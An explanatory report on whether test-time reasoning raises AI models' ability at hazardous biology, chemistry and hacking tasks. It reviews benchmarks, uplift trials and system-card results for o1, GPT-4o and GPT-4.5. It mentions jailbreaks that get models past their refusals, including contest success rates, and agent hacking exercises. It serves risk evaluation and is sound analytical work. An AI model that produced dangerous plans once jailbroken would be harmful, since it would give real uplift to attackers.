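# Does test-time reasoning make AI models better at hazardous technical tasks?

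## What is being compared, and how danger is measured by proxy

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A chat model answers directly. Both write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token takes computation, so a model that works through a problem in writing uses more computation on it. Researchers call this test-time reasoning because the extra computation happens when someone uses the model, not while the developer is building it. It has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. It is harder to establish whether it also makes models better at the technical work behind biological, chemical and computer attacks, partly because testers can seldom assign that work directly.

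Two releases raised the question. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reporting scores well above those of its chat model GPT-4o on most reasoning-heavy tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download it. A revised version of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, could get R1 to produce dangerous plans, and that stronger reasoning makes such plans more feasible to carry out. The warning cites no test of the second claim, which is about the model's competence.

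### Three meanings of "reasoning helps"

"Reasoning helps" can mean that a model does better when it has been trained to reason, when it reasons longer about a single question, or when it can generate a lot of text over many rounds of tool use. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

DeepSeek-AI described the training in detail. To make R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, its engineers took a base model that had learned only to continue text and set it questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required layout, and the training algorithm then compared each reward with the rest of its group:

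advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and, ignoring any reward for formatting, earn 1 while the others earn 0. The right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to write text like the right attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, yet it began to check its own work and try alternatives, and its answers grew longer as its accuracy rose. When the engineers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, length and accuracy both jumped. A comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, therefore combines the effects of what the model learned in training and how much it writes.

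The length of a model's reasoning can also vary after training has ended. OpenAI plotted the effects of training and length separately for o1. Accuracy on a mathematics exam rose with more reinforcement learning, and it rose again when the trained model spent longer thinking. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers several later models that users can run with thinking on or off, including Alibaba's Qwen-3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing the two modes is the cleanest available test of length because the model's parameters stay the same. It doesn't test the effect of the training, because a model with thinking off keeps what it learned through reinforcement learning. Such a model can also still write out a few reasoning steps in its answer, though the tester's output limit affects how much room it has. Shanghai AI Lab capped the output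 of non-reasoning models at 4,096 tokens in its biology and chemistry tests and set no cap for reasoning-enabled ones.

Token budgets matter most for agents, which are models that software connects to tools. An agent runs a command, reads the result, thinks, and runs another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) described cyber tests that gave an agent 2.5 million tokens per attempt, about 76 times the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers at the start of its training. An agent uses part of its budget to read tool output and recover from mistakes. A bigger budget may help by allowing more trial and error with feedback from the system, which could also help a chat model with the same tools. Repeated attempts also raise scores without improving the reasoning in any single attempt. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, counted one of its hacking tasks as passed if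 any of five attempts worked.

### The skills under test

A harmless example shows the difference between planning, protocol design and troubleshooting. Suppose a school class wants to measure how fast baker's yeast gives off gas at different temperatures. Planning means deciding which temperatures to try, how many bottles to use at each, what to buy and what to do first. Protocol design means writing the instructions for how much yeast, sugar and water to put in each bottle, and when to measure the balloon stretched over its neck. If no balloon inflates, troubleshooting means working out why, for example that the water was hot enough to kill the yeast.

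The same skills appear in chemistry and in offensive security, where people work with commands instead of chemicals. One skill can improve without the others. In hacking exercises, OpenAI (2024) found that o1 often started with a reasonable strategy and corrected errors in its own code, but sometimes failed to change strategy when the first one did not work. Laboratory troubleshooting also draws on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

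### Proxy tasks and test formats

Testers rarely ask a model to do the dangerous task itself. Publishing a question about a weapon with its correct answer would give that answer to everyone, and a physical test would be expensive and often illegal. Testers instead use proxy tasks, which require similar skills but involve less sensitive material. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for agents, is designed to test abilities that could help an attacker, keep the information hazard low, and match tasks to separate steps on a path to harm. OpenAI used no classified information in its nuclear tests of o1 and said that this limited which steps it could assess.

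Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest proxy. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, and its makers filtered out the most sensitive material. Two biology experts working without references set a baseline of 60.5% on the biology questions. Every model that Shanghai AI Lab tested in mid-2025 beat that baseline, including some very small ones. Because weak models already do this well, the test has little room left to show a gain from reasoning.

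Multiple-choice options make questions considerably easier. ProtocolQA, part of a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench, describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and asks for the fix. In one harmless question, a copying step has yielded too little genetic material, and the solver picks one of five changes. Human experts score 79% in this format. When OpenAI removed the options from 108 of the questions, the median score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%. Different people took the two versions, but the gap is large enough to make scores from one format a poor guide to scores from the other.

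Open-ended answers are hard to grade. The UK AI Security Institute has models write complete protocols, or step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and uses other language models to score them from 1 to 10 for feasibility. A score below five means that something essential is missing. The institute has had selected protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores reflect actual feasibility. This check matters here because reasoning models tend to give fuller answers, and a grader may reward detail that would make no difference in the laboratory.

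Error-detection benchmarks test a narrower task. BioLP-Bench has 800 test cases made by planting mistakes in published-style protocols. The model must find the mistake that would ruin the experiment and ignore changes that would not. Human experts score 38.4%. ProtocolQA also uses planted errors, and Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, objected that it is unclear how well these resemble real ones and that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They put more weight on the Virology Capabilities Test, which targets tacit knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on its questions in their own sub-fields, so a model can outscore them and still get most questions wrong.

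In a security capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden string. Grading is simple because it only requires checking the string, but the solver knows that a way in exists. The solver is less certain of this in a cyber range, which is a simulated network where an attack has several stages. Shanghai AI Lab found that adding machines with no weakness to a test network made its mid-2025 agents worse at exploiting flaws that they could exploit in isolation. Many got stuck investigating the wrong machine.

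### From a score to harm

An argument that runs from test results to danger has to establish four things:

1. The model scores higher.
2. Its advice is better in real use.
3. People succeed more often with it.
4. Someone causes harm they otherwise could not.

Benchmarks measure only a model's score. To learn how good its advice is, someone has to judge the advice or, better, follow it. OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare models' answers with those of human experts on accuracy and ease of execution. Their ratings are informative, but the experts read the procedures without carrying them out.

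How well people do a task with a model's help depends partly on the people, who may misread good advice or never ask for it. Measuring the model's effect on their performance therefore takes a trial in which some participants have the model and others do not. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where a novice becomes able to perform a complex technical task competently, rather than just learning more about it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for such tests to have clear controls and realistic conditions. A trial that compares people using a reasoning model with people using only the internet measures the combined effect of everything the model offers. To show what the reasoning added, the trial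 would need a comparison group using a chat model, or the same model with thinking off.

Even a successful trial does not show that someone could cause real harm. Ho and Berg list obstacles that written tests miss, including manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, though they grant that many people already have such access. They also note that a laboratory trial can overstate the danger by supplying equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain, or understate it by running for too short a time to reflect a determined attacker's persistence. Evidence about harm itself has to come from investigations of actual misuse.

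In biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds large uplift in access to information, but low and uncertain uplift across the full chain of steps, with no steady rise from one model to the next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written benchmarks with those from laboratories, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately. In cybersecurity, an agent can carry out an attack by itself, so a cyber range comes closer to testing the harmful act than any written biology question does.

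### Competence and willingness

Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, whereas a good score is ambiguous. But a poor score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal usually earns the same mark as a wrong answer. A test full of alarming questions can therefore easily measure how often a model refuses instead of its competence, meaning how well it performs when it tries.

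OpenAI dealt with this by testing o1 in two forms, the launch version and a "pre-mitigation" version without the additional safety training. In the comparison with human experts, it gave no overall result for the launch versions because they consistently refused on certain stages. OpenAI said even its best efforts gave only a lower bound on the models' abilities, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more.

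Where no such version exists, a low score can be nearly impossible to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices worked on a plan involving a dangerous virus. Those using Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 on the scoring rubric, and those using Beam averaged 0.4. Beam may have less biology knowledge, or it may have refused to help. The averages fit both explanations, but the implications are very different if someone later removes the refusals.

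The opposite mistake is to treat willingness as skill. *BioTIER* (2026) is a refusal benchmark. It measures whether a model turns down biological requests at different levels of risk, not whether its help would be any good. The UK AI Security Institute similarly notes that a jailbroken model's answer may be wrong, or useless to a novice. In practice, willingness and skill are hard to measure separately, because a test of willingness can also be affected by how thorough the answers are. In a public jailbreaking contest, 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said this was because o1 wrote longer and more detailed answers once its refusals had failed, so more of them counted as violations.

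Turning thinking on can change how often a model refuses. Shanghai AI Lab scored accuracy and refusal on separate tests and suggested that the two may be independent. On 600 hazardous biology prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67.9% with thinking off and 95.6% with thinking on, while Qwen-3-32b's refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions changed by less than one percentage point for both models. If the hazardous prompts had been graded for correct answers, thinking would probably have made Claude look less capable and Qwen more capable, even though neither model's knowledge had changed much. Questions like those in ProtocolQA largely avoid this problem because they contain little that would prompt a refusal.

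## Why longer reasoning should help with some tasks more than others

A chain of thought gives a model more computation to use on a question and a place to write down intermediate results. The extra text can improve an answer in several ways, and these can help much more on some tasks than on others.

### What the extra text does

The simplest benefit comes from breaking a problem into steps. Suppose the class with the yeast experiment has 12 bottles, each holding 250 ml of a solution with 5 g of sugar per 100 ml. A model working out the total sugar can first write that the bottles hold 3,000 ml, then use that to get 150 g, instead of producing the answer in one step.

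A chain of thought also helps a model satisfy several constraints at once. The class might have 12 bottles, two water baths and a 50-minute lesson, and a plan that respects two of these limits can easily break the third. A model that has written down the limits and its earlier decisions can check each new choice against them. This can take thousands of tokens. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a logic puzzle on a five-by-five grid takes about 2,500 tokens of deduction and an eight-by-eight one about 6,400, even for a solver that never takes a wrong turn.

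Longer reasoning also gives a model room to check and correct its work. A model that rereads its work may notice that 12 times 250 is not 2,500. Checking helps most when a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), recognising a right answer was not much easier than producing one in many early uses of language models, but the gap has widened as people have given models harder work in science and programming.

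Finally, a model can abandon one approach and try another within a single chain of thought, or a user can run many separate attempts and keep the best.

These mechanisms all work only with what the model learned in training and what the prompt contains. A chain of thought can sometimes derive a missing fact from others, but no amount of reasoning will give the temperature at which an obscure strain of yeast stops growing if the model has learned nothing relevant to it.

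The best early evidence on where chains of thought help predates widespread use of reasoning models. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (September 2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between prompting a model to reason step by step and prompting it to answer directly. Step-by-step prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step prompts and 56.1 without. The team also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

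Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution. They had models turn a problem into a formal plan, such as a short computer program, and then either state the answer directly, work through the plan in writing, or give it to software to run. Having the plan accounted for little of the gain. Most came from working through it in writing, and running it in software usually did even better. An agent with a command line already has that software, so written reasoning has to help there by improving the choice of what to run.

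These results are a weaker guide to laboratory planning than they look. "Planning" in this experiment meant translating a word problem into equations or logical statements, and the tests included few plans with many stages. The models were also chat models following a prompt, without the reinforcement learning that produced o1 and R1.

### Why small gains per step matter

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each step works 90% of the time, and a single failure ruins the plan. The plan then succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If the model checks each step and fixes half its errors, each step works 95% of the time and the plan succeeds about 36% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of five percentage points, although the success rate of the whole plan had roughly tripled.

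Checking helps this much only if it is accurate. Suppose the model still fixes half its errors but also makes 5% of the correct steps wrong. Reliability per step is then only 90.5%, and the plan succeeds 14% of the time, so almost all of the benefit is lost.

Checking also doesn't help much with a step that depends on something the model lacks. If 19 steps of a 20-step plan become perfect, but the last requires manual skill and the person has a 20% chance of doing it correctly, the plan still fails 80% of the time. In real procedures, some steps tolerate mistakes and people can repeat others, but a single hard step can still limit how much better reasoning about the other steps helps.

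### Recognising success

Trying alternatives raises the chance that at least one works. A solver with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts, because the chance that all 14 fail is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49%. But this helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A person who picks one of the 14 at random still has only a 5% chance of success.

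The attempts must also be independent. If the solver fails because it lacks a fact, it will probably lack that fact on all 14 attempts.

Software suits this kind of search unusually well. A program runs or crashes, a login works or fails, and the result usually arrives within seconds, often with an error message that narrows down the fault. Fourteen attempts at two minutes each take less than half an hour and use little besides computation. An attacker facing a live defender has less freedom to retry, because failed attempts can attract attention. The UK AI Security Institute has measured cyber success at different token budgets, which bears directly on how much extra search helps.

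In a laboratory, an experimenter may wait days for cells to grow before learning whether a procedure worked. At a week per attempt, 14 attempts made one after another take more than three months. Running them side by side saves time but uses 14 sets of materials and prevents the experimenter from using one result to improve the next attempt. A failed experiment may also reveal little about which step went wrong. A model can generate 14 protocols almost as easily as 14 commands, but the text alone doesn't show which protocol works.

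### When the missing piece is a fact

The most direct test of longer reasoning on factual questions comes from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, September 2025). The researchers gave 14 reasoning models three sets of questions without access to search. SimpleQA questions are about single obscure facts, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric questions cover things that many people want to know. FRAMES questions require combining facts, such as which Pink Floyd album was released in the year Picasso died. The researchers told most models to answer only when sure.

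The researchers then had the models reason for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose by less than two points with nearly three times as much reasoning. GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES rose by three to five points between low and medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort.

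Hallucination, which the researchers measured as the share of all questions a model answered wrongly, often rose with longer reasoning. For GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, it rose by more than 15 percentage points as the reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, it rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions the model had declined to answer at low effort. Its chains of thought sometimes began with a tentative guess, added invented support for it and ended by stating it confidently.

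There were exceptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA as their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, apparently because the smallest budget had cut off their reasoning. Grok-3 mini and a small model derived from R1 hallucinated less with more thinking, but in about nine out of ten of the SimpleQA cases that improved, the models had declined to answer.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that explains the plateau. It treats an obscure fact as arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the question favours one candidate answer over another. The truth can then affect the model's output only through what the model learned in training, and further computation cannot add information about it. If there are *m* equally likely candidates and the model holds *I* bits of information about the right one, then:

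chance of error ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) ÷ log₂ *m*

For a stranger's birthday, *m* is 365. A model that has learned nothing about it has *I* = 0, so it must be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. Blind guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose. The proof does not apply to facts that a model could infer from others, or to a model that can look things up. On 200 hard research questions, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool. Without one, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by more than ten percentage points.

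The study's title refers only to additional thinking in models that already do some. Zhao and colleagues also compared some thinking with none or almost none. With thinking, GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% to 41.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.9 points and two small Qwen3 models gained nothing.

### Facts that the model has stored but cannot reach

A little thinking can help with facts because models can store a fact and still fail to recall it without thinking. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. The models then answered ordinary questions about the same facts, worded in different ways and asked both forwards and backwards. The strongest models had stored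 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without thinking.

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of facts it had not stored. Thinking helped most with rare facts. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least-visited pages and by 11.3 points for facts from the most popular pages.

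In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from computation alone. The gain peaked at around 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. Most of the remaining benefit came from recalling related facts, which made the right answer easier to reach. To name the tenth king of Nepal, for example, it helps to list the first nine. But recall can mislead the model, because it may make those facts up. Chains of thought with only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. A gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question.

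The two sets of findings are consistent. A modest amount of thinking helps a model recall facts that it misses when answering directly, but further thinking helps much less. Better training may shift this plateau a little. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling a reasoning model to think step by step added about one point on two factual tests and nothing on mathematics, which suggests that models have learned to reason better about mathematics than about facts.

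For laboratory work, the benefit of longer reasoning therefore probably depends on whether anyone wrote the relevant knowledge down. A model may have learned an obscure detail from a published paper but have trouble recalling it, in which case longer reasoning should help. It is much less likely to have learned tacit knowledge that was never published. This is an extrapolation from Wikipedia facts, which are very different from bench technique.

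### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

More thinking can also lower accuracy on questions a model would otherwise get right. Gema and colleagues designed tasks to show this. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant mathematics and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but about 85–90% with long reasoning. When no reasoning length was set for DeepSeek's R1, its accuracy on prompts with five distractions was about 70% when its reasoning was shortest and about 30% when it was longest.

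In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to plausible but weaker ones such as sleep and stress. Giving it a few worked examples largely fixed this. On logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for most models when the models chose how long to reason, but some models improved with more thinking when the researchers set the budget.

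A model may write a long answer because it has already gone wrong, so comparing its short and long answers doesn't show that the length caused the errors. The experiments with set budgets are better evidence, and they show smaller and less consistent losses. The researchers also chose tasks that would expose the problem, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Still, the distraction result is relevant to troubleshooting, because someone describing a failed experiment will usually include many details unrelated to the failure.

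### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable rather than teaching them new solutions. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, which is the same quantity as in the 14-attempt example. With one attempt, the trained models beat the base models they started from, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The trained models seemed to have become better at finding familiar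 solutions while losing some of the rarer ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did add new solutions.

A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also right. By this measure, the trained model it examined stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

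They also showed how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning behind it. Suppose a quarter of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which gives it 10% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, sound attempts have an average advantage of +1.3 and unsound ones −0.4, so training favours sound reasoning even though no one grades the reasoning itself.

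This reply is good but not decisive. Another language model judged the reasoning, with spot checks by people. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the worry about lucky guesses and read the reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems that the base model could solve. The model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. And Wen and colleagues' calculation requires some attempts to be sound before training, because otherwise training has no sound reasoning to favour.

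The February 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* called the dispute unresolved. Later evidence mostly supports the view that training makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that an untrained small model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the grade-school math problems it había otherwise got right only after training. Sustained training did bring a modest real gain in reasoning.

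The most detailed accounting is *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), which compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. At tight token budgets, most of the change came from whether the model finished its answer within the budget. When the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, training made it right more often. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets, and when Yang rechecked 144 such physics problems, only 3.5% were confirmed.

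*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests why experiments disagree. A model may have all the component skills for a task and still never combine them into a complete solution. In Qu's experiments on small models, reinforcement learning could fail entirely in such cases, but it brought large gains after a little supervised training produced the first few complete solutions. On this view, reinforcement learning can teach a model new combinations of skills, provided the model already has the skills and sometimes combines them correctly.

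Reliability seems the better description of the models in these experiments. But the largest model had 32 billion parameters, and most of the problems were in mathematics, physics or code. The experiments do not establish what much longer training does for the largest commercial models.

Greater reliability alone may be enough to aid misuse. If training raised the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 51%, one attempt would be as likely to succeed as 14 attempts with the weaker model. An attacker who can test each attempt in software could get the same result by running the weaker model for longer. In a laboratory, those 14 attempts could take months and 14 sets of materials, so an attacker there has much more to gain from being right the first time, if reasoning can remove the remaining obstacle.

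### Predictions

If this account is right, reasoning should help most in offensive security, where an agent can work out its next step from a system's output and quickly find out whether that step worked. As the token budget grows, success rates there should keep rising after scores on closed-book questions have leveled off.

In biology and chemistry, longer reasoning should help a lot with calculations, deductions from data in the prompt, and spotting a step that contradicts the rest of a protocol. On tests of recall, turning reasoning on should help somewhat, especially with obscure published facts, but extending it should add little. Gains should be smallest where success depends on unpublished know-how or manual skill, so people using a reasoning model should improve more at writing a plan than at carrying it out.

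If longer thinking alone led to a large gain on questions that truly require tacit knowledge, that would count against this account. Such a result would need careful interpretation, because any question with a written answer may test something a model could have learned from text or worked out from the details given.

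## What developers reported when reasoning models replaced chat models

Developers supplied the first evidence on these predictions because they test each new model before release and often compare it with an older one. When OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, it published a system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests) that used GPT-4o as the baseline. Both models are now far behind the best, but the card is still useful because it compares a reasoning model with a chat model on a wide range of biology tests.

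### How o1 did in biology

o1 gained most on virology. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses AI models for biological risk, supplied 350 troubleshooting questions with images as well as text, and the model had to pick one answer from a list. o1 scored 59%, which was 18 points more than GPT-4o. On BioLP-Bench, where the model looks for a planted mistake, o1 scored 33–34%, and o1-preview, the early version from September 2024, scored 36%. Those were gains of 13 to 16 points over GPT-4o, and they brought the models close to the experts' average of 38.4%. On the 108 ProtocolQA questions without answer options, o1 beat GPT-4o by only eight points, or about nine questions, and stayed well below the median scientist's 42%.

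OpenAI also built a set of 50 open-ended questions about tacit knowledge. The questions came from virologists and molecular biologists, who described problems from their own careers whose solutions were not widely known. All the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points. This result counts against the account in the previous section, which predicts the smallest gains where success depends on unpublished know-how. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than how long it reasoned, and 11 points is only five or six of the 50 questions. The models may also have worked out some of the answers from details in the questions.

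Another test in the card gives some reason to suspect this. OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote multiple-choice questions that only people who had tried a procedure, or knew someone who had, should be able to answer. The median expert scored 57%. Every model, including GPT-4o, beat that without any lab experience, so either the models had learned the know-how from text or many of the questions could be answered without it. o1 did better than GPT-4o, but no model beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

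The card's long-form questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat. The o1 models often did much better than GPT-4o on four of them, but every model did poorly on the fifth, ideation, which means coming up with a plan. o1-preview graded the answers. OpenAI checked its marks against a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the grader, but it may still give higher marks to the kind of answer that closely related models produce.

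Reasoning brought no clear advantage when models had to carry out tasks instead of answering questions. OpenAI gave agents tasks that a laboratory assistant might do on a computer, such as ordering DNA from a supplier. It judged GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model older than GPT-4o, to be the most capable agent, followed by o1-preview. None of the agents was reliable across the tasks.

### What the experts concluded

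OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare model answers to long-form questions with human answers. The human answers came from the three best responses to each question by experts who had used the internet. The version of o1 without the additional safety training won 75% of comparisons on accuracy, 69% on ease of understanding and 80% on ease of carrying out the procedure. GPT-4o was roughly level with the human experts on all three measures.

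These are large margins, but the smaller o1-mini did about as well as o1, especially on accuracy and understanding. On SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, o1-mini scored 7% and o1 scored 47%. If knowledge had decided the comparisons, o1 should have been well ahead of o1-mini. Reasoning may have made up for o1-mini's lack of knowledge. The evaluators may also have preferred o1's answers because they were more detailed than GPT-4o's. OpenAI formatted the human answers to reduce differences in style, but that would not remove differences in how much information the answers contained.

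In a smaller study, six biology experts spent a week answering long-form questions with o1's help. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone and said it sped up their searches. Two said it gave them information they would not have found online. o1 also invented some details. The study relied on the experts' own impressions and had no group using GPT-4o, so it does not measure how much reasoning helped.

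OpenAI also had specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, test whether o1 could help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium risk, 12 Low and none High or Critical. The model was good at pulling together published work, but the specialists found that it was not significantly more helpful than existing resources for designing something both new and feasible.

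Those scenarios are almost the only evidence on chemistry in the card. OpenAI ran a chemistry knowledge test and a test on the structure of organic molecules but left out the results. Its rating for "chemical and biological" risk is therefore based mostly on evidence about biology.

### Hacking exercises

o1 did worse in security than we would expect if feedback from software made reasoning especially valuable. OpenAI gave it more than a hundred capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a Linux system with standard hacking tools, and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and rated o1 Low risk for cybersecurity.

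This is weak evidence against the prediction, since o1 and o1-preview are both reasoning models. The scoring could also hide a gain. Suppose a chat model solves a challenge on 20% of attempts and a reasoning model solves it on 60%. Over 12 independent attempts, their chances of solving it at least once are 93% and almost 100%, so tripling the success rate per attempt raises the score by only about seven points. If reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability, a 12-attempt score will often understate the improvement.

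### Why the gains cannot be credited to reasoning alone

o1 was not GPT-4o with a chain of thought added. OpenAI trained it on a mix of public, licensed and custom data, and filtered out some sensitive material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. New data could raise a model's scores and filtering could lower them, so the effect of reasoning might be larger or smaller than the difference between the two models. o1 also answered nine points more of the SimpleQA questions correctly than GPT-4o did, and better recall would help on a virology test whatever its cause.

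The software around a model also affects performance, sometimes more than the model does. On a laboratory-assistant task that involved finding a genome file in a public archive, o1 succeeded 83% of the time with one set of tools and 17% with another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found a similar effect on general computer tasks. With simple software, o1 appeared to do worse than a model that was already public. After METR adapted the software, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 did better than the best public model running on the simple software.

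Safety training can change scores even on tests where models seldom refuse. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), SecureBio tested two reasoning models, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, alongside "helpful-only" versions trained not to refuse. On a test about human pathogens, o3 scored 58.3% and its helpful-only version 46.0%. For gpt-5-thinking, the scores were 53.7% and 42.9%. All four models reasoned, but a change in the final stage of training came with a drop of 11 or 12 points, more than o1's whole gain on ProtocolQA.

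A reasoning model's gain over GPT-4o, the chat baseline, can depend on which version of GPT-4o the tester used, because OpenAI updated the model repeatedly while keeping the name. On a test of facts about people, OpenAI reported 50% accuracy for GPT-4o in December 2024 and 28% in February 2025.

### A larger chat model as a partial check

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a chat model like GPT-4o and its largest model at the time (OpenAI, 2025). Its results show how far a developer could get by making a chat model bigger and more knowledgeable. OpenAI tested it on many of the same tasks as o1. The GPT-4o scores below are calculated from the gains that OpenAI reported.

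| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, one answer from a list | 41% | 56% | 59% | 40% (average) |
| BioLP-Bench | about 20% | 29% | 33–34% | 38.4% (average) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | about 16% | 18% | 24% | 42% (median) |
| High-school CTFs, 12 attempts | not given | 53% | 46% | not given |
| Collegiate CTFs, 12 attempts | not given | 16% | 13% | not given |
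| Professional CTFs, 12 attempts | not given | 2% | 13% | not given |

On the virology test, o1 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o, and the chat model GPT-4.5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o. This is a strong reason not to credit all of o1's gain to reasoning. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored 72%, the same as deep research, an OpenAI agent that reasons and can search the web. On WMDP's biology questions, GPT-4.5 scored 85%, and o1 and the smaller reasoning model o3-mini both scored 86%. All three tests list possible answers, and a model that knows more can often recognise the right one.

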